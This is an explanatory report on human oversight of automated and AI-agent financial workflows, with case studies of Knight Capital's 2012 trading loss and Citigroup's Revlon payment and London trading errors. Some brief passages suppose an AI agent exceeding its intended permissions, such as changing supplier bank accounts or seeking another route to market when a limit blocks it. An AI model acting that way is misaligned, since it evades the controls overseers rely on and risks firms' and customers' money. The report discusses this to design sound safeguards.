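# Human review of autonomous financial workflows and the named individuals who answer for them

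## Automated financial workflows and the people who check and answer for them

An automated financial workflow is a series of steps that software follows to complete a business task, such as paying a bill, pricing a loan or closing the month's accounts. Banks, insurers and other financial firms have used such workflows for decades. People build them, check them and answer for them when they go wrong. Firms usually divide these duties so that one person's mistake or fraud does not lead directly to a payment. Artificial intelligence complicates this division because a workflow that uses it can start to behave differently without anyone rewriting it.

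Suppose an insurer orders forty office chairs at £200 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for £8,000. Software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the insurer agreed to buy) and the delivery note (what arrived), which accountants call a three-way match. It then approves or holds the invoice. If it approves the invoice, it sends the payment instruction to the bank and posts the expense to the accounts. Here the delivery note lists only thirty-eight chairs, so the insurer owes £7,600.

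### Scripts, models and agents

A fixed script handles the missing chairs by following a rule its programmer wrote in advance. The rule may be that the insurer pays if the three documents agree to within 1%, and a clerk reviews everything else. The gap here is 5%, so the invoice goes to a clerk, as it would every time the same documents arrived.

A statistical model can be part of such a script. Programmers fit the model to past data instead of writing its rule by hand. They might use thousands of old invoices that staff had marked as genuine or fraudulent, and the model then scores each new invoice. The script still sets the order of the steps and what happens at each score. For example, an invoice that scores below 0.80 moves on towards payment, and one that scores 0.80 or above is stopped.

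An AI agent receives a goal, such as clearing the day's invoices, and a set of software tools, and works out the steps itself. In the case of the thirty-eight chairs, it could search the warehouse records for a second delivery, ask the supplier for a credit note, pay £7,600, or hold the whole invoice. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities internationally, describes agents in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, treats them as a third generation of financial automation, after rule-based algorithms and machine learning, and argues that they differ more in how much of the task the software covers than in how clever the model is.

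*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of independence, in which an agent assists, recommends, acts with approval or acts autonomously. In the insurer's case, the agent would gather the three documents, propose paying £7,600, pay once a clerk agrees, or pay without approval. The same model can be used at every level, but the firm needs far better evidence to defend a payment the agent made alone than one a clerk decided on after reading the agent's summary.

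The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of them reported active adoption of agentic AI. That comprises 29% of respondents that were only piloting it and 23% at more mature stages. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and 37% of them had fewer than fifty employees. Keen adopters were probably more likely to respond, as the Centre warns, so the true share across the industry may well be lower. The 52% figure also does not separate agents that release payments from agents that summarise documents.

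### Four ways a workflow changes without an order to change it

An autonomous change is a change in what a workflow does that no person specifically ordered. Someone may have ordered a related change, such as a retraining or a new tool, without asking to change which invoices the insurer pays.

Retraining on new data affects ordinary statistical models as much as AI agents. If the insurer refits its fraud model every quarter, an invoice that would have scored 0.79 and gone through in March may score 0.81 and be stopped in April. Han found this effect in real credit applications, using a conventional scoring model and no agent. A routine refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the cut-off for a loan. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation does not account for it.

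A supplier's model update can change a firm's automated decisions even when the firm's own settings stay the same. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside companies, and 76% used models from one supplier, OpenAI, so a single update can affect many firms at once. To test the effect of updates, Han wrote 32 financial cases and ran each three times, with the same instructions, on four successive releases of Claude Opus, a model from the American company Anthropic, spanning 185 days. The second release matched the first on every case. Agreement then fell to 0.906, or 29 of 32 cases, and every changed verdict became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so an auditor could not tell from the overall rate which decisions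 to reopen. Three cases is a small number, however, and the new verdicts may have been better.

Changes to an agent's set-up, such as new tools, prompts or memory, can expand what it does well beyond their intended purpose. The Financial Stability Board warned of this in its final guidance of October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Suppose the insurer's staff let the agent edit the supplier list so that they no longer have to correct addresses themselves. The agent can now also change the bank account that receives the payments. An agent that keeps notes may record that this supplier's missing chairs always arrive within a week, and pay the full £8,000 the next time some are missing.

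Splitting the work among several agents also changes the set-up. In another of Han's experiments, a single agent and a ten-agent arrangement used the same model on the same cases, with the randomness in the model's output switched off. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. This shows that a seemingly technical change can change decisions. The figure can't be used as an estimate for a commercial system, because the model was small and the roles Han gave the agents partly shaped the direction of the shift.

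The fourth way requires no alteration. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so an agent may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next. When Han left the randomness on, the ten-agent arrangement produced different intermediate records on repeated runs of all 32 cases, and different final verdicts on 25 of them. Some of the differences in the records were only in wording. A much stronger commercial model was far more consistent, departing from its usual verdict in one run out of 960. That run turned a clear credit approval into a referral because of a single late payment, a decision a human lender could also have defended. Han treats it as a counterexample to any guarantee of repeatability, not as a failure rate.

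### Why a test passed at approval goes out of date

Before the insurer lets a workflow make payments, somebody tests it, typically on a batch of old invoices with known answers. The result for a fixed script stays valid until a programmer edits the code or the kind of invoice changes. The result for an agent applies only to the tested combination of model release, instructions, tools, stored notes and division of labour, any of which can be different a week later. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) also note in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that traditional validation assumes stable behaviour, whereas the behaviour of systems that keep learning drifts over time.

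The obvious remedy, freezing the combination, works to a degree. A small model on a local machine, with its version fixed and its randomness off, gave its usual verdict in all 320 of Han's runs. A hosted model with a dated release and the same setting did so in 319. But a firm that rents a model can freeze only what the supplier allows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the randomness to zero, so a firm that relied on that setting to replay old decisions cannot use it with this model. Freezing also takes storage and computing power, and reduces flexibility.

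A test that measures only consistency can mislead in a less obvious way. When Han raised the number of agents from five to forty, the average share of runs that matched the usual verdict rose from 0.750 to 0.875, but the larger arrangement escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a smaller arrangement had cleared. Similarly, an invoice agent that held every invoice would get a perfect score for consistency. A useful test batch therefore includes both invoices that the workflow should pay and invoices that it should stop, and the tester counts errors of both kinds.

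Han concludes that a firm should renew its authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence materially changes, rather than wait for an annual review. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Han invented the 32 cases used in the experiments on model releases and arrangements of agents. But the recommendation does not depend much on the percentages, because after even one component changes, the firm is running a different system from the one it tested.

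### Who builds, who checks and who answers

A designer builds or configures the workflow and sets its permissions. At the insurer, a systems analyst in the finance department does this, connecting the agent to the bank and letting it pay up to £10,000 without approval. A reviewer is someone who did not build the workflow and who checks it, changes to it or its individual actions. The clerk who examines held invoices and the specialist who tests a new model release before it goes live are both reviewers. The accountable individual, here the finance director, is a named person who must answer, inside the firm or to a regulator, for how the workflow is controlled.

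Responsibility for a task differs from accountability for a result. The clerk is responsible for comparing the delivery note with the invoice. If she lets the £8,000 through, she has to explain one missed discrepancy. The finance director has to explain why the insurer overpaid, including how many invoices the clerk had to check that day, whether anyone had allowed for automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), and why no later check caught the error. If an agent does the comparison instead, the director is still accountable for the result. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that the Board took this view in its June draft, even for agents monitored mostly by other machines.

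Opinion in the industry is less settled. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators said the regulated financial firm should bear primary responsibility for AI, but only 18% of firms agreed. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case. Even the regulators' answer does not specify who within the firm should be responsible.

The finance director needs records to answer for a payment six months later. Han defines a decision's "Verifiability Gap" as the amount by which the verification that the delegated authority requires exceeds what the retained evidence can support, or zero if the evidence suffices. The insurer can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping fuller records of each step, or preserving the exact model and data so that someone can run the decision again.

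Firms also separate duties within each transaction. Under the maker-checker rule, whoever starts a transaction may not also approve it. One clerk enters the payment and another releases it. An agent that reads the invoice, creates the payment and approves it breaks the rule. Adding a second agent as checker satisfies the wording, but the protection may be thin if the second agent sees only the first one's summary. Han expresses the limit as an inequality:

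I(C; Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × I(C; S₁)

C is the original case, S₁ the first agent's output and Y the final decision. I measures how much information one item carries about another, and each η, between 0 and 1, caps the share of that information that a later stage passes on. With two later stages at 0.8 each, the decision can reflect at most 64% of what the first output contained. If the first summary leaves out the two missing chairs, no later agent can learn about them from that summary. The limit applies only while later agents depend entirely on what earlier ones hand over, so the insurer can avoid it by giving the checker the original invoice and delivery note.

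Larger firms also apply this separation between departments and call it the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, here the accounts-payable department, which runs the invoice workflow and owns its risks from day to day. The second line, the risk function, sets standards and challenges the department, for instance by objecting when the agent gains permission to edit bank details. The third line, internal audit, independently checks whether the other two did their work and reports to the board.

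### Ways to hold or stop a workflow

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. If an insurer receives 200 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to review, that is ten hours of work, and reviewers are more tempted to approve invoices without checking them as the backlog grows. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person monitors the system and steps in only when needed. This takes less staff time, but the bank may already have sent the money by the time the person notices a problem. Many designs combine the two by letting the agent work alone until it meets a condition that requires it to stop and ask a person. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance recommends basing these conditions on risk.

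Such a condition is a guardrail, the general term for any built-in restriction on what a workflow may do. The table shows how the insurer might set the main controls, using invented amounts.

| Control | How it works | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Blocks an action, and the user cannot override it | No single payment above £50,000 |
| Soft warning | Alerts the user, who can dismiss it and continue | A message that only 38 of 40 chairs arrived |
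| Approval trigger | Makes an agent stop and ask a person | A new bank account, or an amount above £10,000 |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold | Payments pause once the day's total passes £2 million |
| Kill switch | Lets a person stop the system at once | A manager cuts off the agent's access to the bank |

A circuit breaker or a kill switch can stop a workflow, but neither can recover money that has already left. A circuit breaker works automatically, but it responds only to the quantity its designer chose to measure. A kill switch can be used for any kind of problem, but someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to press it.

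How tight these controls should be depends on what counts as a material loss, meaning one large enough to affect the firm's results, its customers or its investors' judgement. That amount varies by firm. The Financial Stability Board likewise suggests stronger practices for large, complex and highly connected firms, and for AI in critical functions. Overpaying £400 for chairs is not material to any insurer. But suppose that, after a model update, the agent starts overpaying every invoice by the same 5%. With 200 invoices a day averaging £8,000, the insurer loses £80,000 a day, or £400,000 in a working week. No single payment looks unusual. The daily total rises from £1.6 million to £1.68 million, well below the £2 million that would trip the circuit breaker, so the loss continues until somebody compares the payments with the deliveries.

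## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty software change and no limit on losses

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million on them. Programmers had written the software's rules by hand, and it contained no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, published the fullest account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

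### The old code and the missed server

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. Part of that trading went through an order router called SMARS, which took in a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, for example, SMARS might send five child orders for 200 each. It had to stop once it had bought all 1,000, so some part of the software had to count the shares already bought.

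Knight once used a function called Power Peg, which included a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but nobody retested it. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a retest could have exposed the fault seven years before it did any damage. Deleting the code in 2003 would have removed the risk.

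In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting attached to an order. A "yes" would start the new function on an updated server, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. A reviewer of the design could have caught this by asking what would happen if one server missed the update. The old code would probably not have responded to a new flag.

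Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. The SEC judged that "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event.

An automatic comparison of versions would have caught the same mistake. A short program can calculate a fingerprint of the files on each server, and at Knight it would have found seven that matched and one that differed. The servers are supposed to differ for a few days during a staged installation, so the comparison has to run after the last stage and keep the new function switched off until all eight match. The staging gave Knight little protection because the exchange's programme did not begin until every server was supposed to be ready.

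### Ninety-seven emails

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight received orders for early trading that qualified for the new programme. As the router processed them, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. The emails referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A useful alert would have gone to someone with the authority to keep the router off the market until an engineer had explained the error. The SEC thought that including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That view may rely on hindsight, since the SEC did not report how many such emails staff received on an ordinary morning. But anyone who knew the router and read the messages should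 have noticed that they named a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have caught the mismatch.

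The router sent millions of orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC's formal order reports "over 4 million executions", meaning completed trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. The SEC's press release (2013) instead gives more than 4 million as the number of orders sent. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies and ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned.

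The loss averages out as follows:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

Knight's loss averaged about $170,000 a second. The rate varied somewhat, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got out of its positions. The positions grew faster than the loss, reaching a combined $6.65 billion long and short, or roughly $148 million a minute.

Those trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. At the average pace, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second. But nobody had connected the limit to a control that could block orders, so the router kept sending them. One trading group at Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. A similar shutdown tied to the whole firm's exposure would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood what had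 gone wrong.

Knight had a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Senior staff used a monitoring screen called PMON, where they saw large positions building up at the market open. The screen did not show the applicable limits, so viewers had to know them already. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the large positions had come from.

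Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it installed correctly. Reverting to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault, so orders arriving at those servers now started Power Peg too, making the problem worse.

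Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A good procedure would have required staff to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault, and named someone who could order the disconnection. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, which is still serious but about a ninth of the actual loss.

The loss was material to Knight, whose shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival trading firm, helped rescue Knight and merged with it in 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) described Knight as having been on the edge of bankruptcy. In the shares of 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume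 while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid or received worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### The rule Knight had already certified

The law already required the controls that Knight lacked. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, or that let customers do so. The table lists the rule's main requirements, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), alongside the SEC's findings.

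| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check as they left it |
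| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document, still missing an important trading desk until July 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The limits have to work before a trade takes place. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker must use automated checks whenever an electronic system helps carry out an order. A screen such as PMON, which shows positions after the trades, cannot meet that requirement. The rule lets each broker choose the dollar amount of its limits, but the broker must be able to explain why it chose that amount and how it meaningfully limits the possible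 loss.

One of Knight's existing controls stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it missed this problem. It did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind. Even where the control did apply, it would have allowed any number of trades as long as each was close to the current price.

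Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had also had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test to produce live prices and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system and added a check of test data to its list, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response. That criticism seems the most useful one for reviewers elsewhere, because asking the question could have led Knight's reviewers to the router nine months before August 2012.

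### What the chief executive signed

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It should have confirmed that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. He also had a report containing certifications from eight senior employees, with a similar error. They all believed that Knight complied.

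The faulty wording was itself a breach, but correcting it would not have stopped Power Peg. Nine people had signed relying on reviews that did not cover the part of the system that failed, and a certificate of this kind is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Market Access Rule*, from the US industry's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), likewise describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. A separate US law requires executives to certify controls over financial reporting.

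The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about what the firm had lost every 70 seconds on average. It also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first case under the rule. The firm was the only respondent, so the SEC sanctioned no individual in the case, and *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the entry in New York University's enforcement database (NYU SEED), also lists the firm as the defendant. The order names neither the technician nor the chief executive, who had to certify the controls under the rule.

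In 2016, FINRA issued a notice about registering people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms. Registration makes designers easier to identify, though it would probably not have covered a technician who only copied finished code. The market access rule was still in force in June 2026, when the SEC proposed amending it to match changes to other trading rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

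### European kill functions and exchange halts

The European Union goes further on emergency stops. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), later numbered 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, the requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, and the UK has kept the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

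The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms may combine switches and procedures across several systems instead of using one kill switch. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any chosen group of them, at once.

Cancelling orders would have only partly helped Knight. It cannot reverse completed trades, and a router that is still running will replace the cancelled orders with new ones. Someone must also switch off the router, and the EU regulation separately requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm when stressed markets make it necessary. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind every order, which would have helped Knight's staff trace the positions in the 33 Account.

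The regulation also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. The firm must record what changed, when, and who made and approved the change, and it must set limits in advance on the number, price and value of orders. But approval would not necessarily have caught Knight's failure to copy the new code to its eighth server, because the approver could have signed without checking that server.

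A firm's own circuit breaker tracks that firm's orders, positions or losses and stops only its trading, while an exchange's trading halt responds to prices and stops everyone trading in a share or in the whole market. The SEC's staff mention two US measures for individual shares: the single-stock circuit breaker and "limit up-limit down", which keeps trades within a price band.

Exchange halts would have been a poor substitute for a limit inside Knight. If an exchange had halted any share that moved by 10%, Knight could probably still have traded most of the rest, because the SEC reported moves of that size in only 37 of the 154 companies. A market-wide halt would have been even less likely to help, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in nearly equal amounts, and the effects on an index would largely have cancelled out.

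Exchanges can also act against a single firm. Article 18 of the EU's rules for trading venues, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), lets an exchange cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm is technically unable to do so itself or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This gives some protection when a firm loses control of its systems, but the exchange cannot see the firm's positions elsewhere, so it is badly placed to judge how much the firm can afford to lose.

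### If the router had been an AI agent

Nobody at Knight ordered Power Peg back into use, so its return was an autonomous change, even though an incomplete installation caused it. The fault was in code that an engineer could read, and the same flag on the same server would start the same function each time. Finding the cause could take longer with an AI agent. Han's experiments with repeated financial decisions suggest that the agent might not repeat its mistake when engineers rerun the same order.

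Comparing files across servers would also be less reliable, because eight copies of an agent can make different decisions even when their files match. A reviewer would have to test each copy's behavior too. Restoring an earlier model would not be enough if the agent kept notes or permissions that had contributed to the error.

Knight's router sent huge numbers of orders for the same few customers, so a check for duplicates would probably have caught the error. An agent might instead place orders that differ in stock, size and timing, each with a plausible explanation. A cap on total exposure would still work, because it does not depend on why the orders are wrong. But an agent with several tools might try another route if one is blocked, so the cap has to cover every route to the market, and the agent must not have permission to change it.

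European supervisors have started to consider AI within these rules. In February 2026 ESMA published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which covers limits before trading, testing, outsourcing and, more briefly, AI. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing is not binding. The briefing clarifies that trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any part of an order, such as its price or size, even when a human intervenes, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore cannot avoid the requirements for testing and a kill function just by having a trader approve an agent's orders.

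## Citigroup, 2020 and 2022: human checks that let errors through

Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, had people approving its transactions, unlike Knight, where nobody approved the orders that Power Peg sent. Two large errors still got past Citigroup's approvers. In August 2020 three people approved a payment that sent about $900 million instead of $7.8 million. In May 2022 a trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Both errors involved a person's misunderstanding or slip and conventional software, not AI.

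### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 it had to pass on $7.8 million of interest as part of a restructuring. Most of the debt was not due for another three years (Dickinson Law, *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). Staff used a program called Flexcube to calculate the interest owed to each lender and send the money.

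Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the later dispute in federal court in New York, explained in his February 2021 judgment how the payment went wrong. Flexcube could not easily pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank. To divert it, they had to fill in three fields, Principal, Front and Fund. They filled in only Principal, so Flexcube also sent the lenders the principal, using Citibank's own money.

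Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, one more than the usual maker-checker rule requires. The maker, who entered the transaction, and the checker, who reviewed the entry, both worked for Wipro, an outside contractor. The final approver was a senior manager at Citibank. The Principal field contained the wash account's number, and all three people believed this was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The manager wrote in his approval that the principal was going to the wash account. They could have learned from the Flexcube manual that all three fields were necessary.

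Flexcube displayed a warning that funds were about to leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm, but it did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would have been accurate even if the staff had entered everything correctly, and it gave them no particular reason to stop.

Extra approvers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each approver misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same error only once in a thousand times:

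0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if all three approvers have learned the same wrong rule about the software, an error that gets past the first will probably get past the other two, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to one in ten. Citibank's approvers were much closer to this second case.

A different check could have caught the error even though all three misunderstood Flexcube. Citibank expected to send $7.8 million, but the transaction came to more than a hundred times that. If the approval screen had shown the total about to leave the bank next to the amount expected, they could have seen the mismatch without knowing what the Front and Fund fields did. A hard limit could also have blocked any payment larger than the money Revlon had provided for it.

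### The lawsuit over $500 million

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued them. Judge Furman ruled for the lenders in February 2021. Under a New York rule called discharge for value, a creditor that receives money it is owed may keep it if it did not know that the payment was a mistake. The payments matched the lenders' loans to the cent, and the judge found it reasonable for the lenders to think that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had paid on purpose.

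A federal appeals court set that ruling aside in September 2022. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that a prudent investor would have asked Citibank about the payment. It also held that the rule covers only debts already due, which this one was not. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's case record, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

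### The London trader's basket of shares

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup's London trading firm received a request to sell futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). A trader set out to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. Two UK regulators later published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

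One tool for building such a basket of shares was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into a system called PTE. PTE had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader meant to order $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

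The trader did check the size of the basket. A field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index, but the price feed was down and PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the 58 million they expected. Several other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. Leaving the field blank when the price was missing could have prevented this part of the error.

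The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in PTE stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
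| Orders continued until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values do not add up exactly because of rounding. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Some of those sales came from orders that its controls later suspended. The total would have been much higher if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day.

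An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Soft warnings and hard limits

At 08:56, PTE opened a box containing 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken about forty screenfuls. The PRA counted 65 warnings about hard limits, and the other 646 were soft. PTE let the trader choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list.

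The soft warning for baskets worth more than $100 million should have been the most useful. The order triggered it, but PTE could not calculate the total without the missing price data. The warning appeared at the bottom of the list and showed only that PTE could not find the value.

PTE then displayed a final confirmation with the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. A visible total therefore might not have prevented the mistaken Revlon payment. The London trader had just dismissed 711 warnings and had already checked a figure that looked right. A total is easier to notice if it appears beside the amount the person intended, or if the person has to retype it, but neither regulator tested such a design.

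The hard limits worked regardless of what the trader noticed. One blocked any order worth more than $2 billion in a single stock, and the other any order for more than 200 million shares. Together they removed more than half of the basket's value. But neither limited the basket as a whole, so 349 orders just under $2 billion each could have totalled almost $700 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup had not added it to the London desk's version of PTE. The FCA concluded that this limit would have cancelled the entire order. Another limit, which Citigroup already applied in London to orders sent to the market by a different route, would also have cancelled it. That limit blocked any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. A reviewer could have found both gaps by listing the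 limits for each desk and route and asking about every difference.

A hard limit must allow the largest legitimate transaction, so it will miss smaller errors. If the trader had added a zero and ordered $580 million of shares, a $4 billion limit would have let the order through. The soft warning at $100 million would have been the right control for that mistake, as long as the trader read it. A firm therefore needs a hard limit to stop amounts that nobody could have intended and a few clear warnings for large orders that might be genuine.

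Citigroup introduced the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error. It also lowered the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million and extended the volume-based limit to the route this basket had taken.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Two other groups at Citigroup could have stopped the sales. The trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each incoming order worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and a desk that usually dealt with outside clients was covering. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause, and it did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything,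 and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking in a different system that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The trader expected the desk to have gained about $1.1 billion of exposure to shares, but the screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. This was the only human check that worked that morning, and in it the trader compared the result of the trade with a figure they already had in mind.

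One automatic control, which suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, also worked less well than it should have. With its threshold at 15%, it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since.

The PRA found several earlier warnings. In August 2020 internal auditors reported that managers on other share-trading desks did not monitor whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits, including those in PTE. In November 2020 engineers updated how PTE handled clients' orders and mistakenly applied the change to Citigroup's own orders too. Nobody had told the trading desk about the update. The trader closed the pop-up that mentioned the problem and later explained that traders received it frequently.

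In May 2021 Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. Months earlier, staff had asked engineers to turn off one duplicated check, and a bug had turned off several others with it. The monitoring staff received no alerts because the control that should have generated them was off, and the exchange noticed the orders first. A reviewer can take reassurance from an absence of alerts only if somebody has recently tested that the alerts still work.

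In May 2024 the FCA fined the London firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses in trading controls from April 2018 to May 2022, and the regulator criticised the firm for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. Neither regulator's notice imposed a penalty on the trader.

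### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

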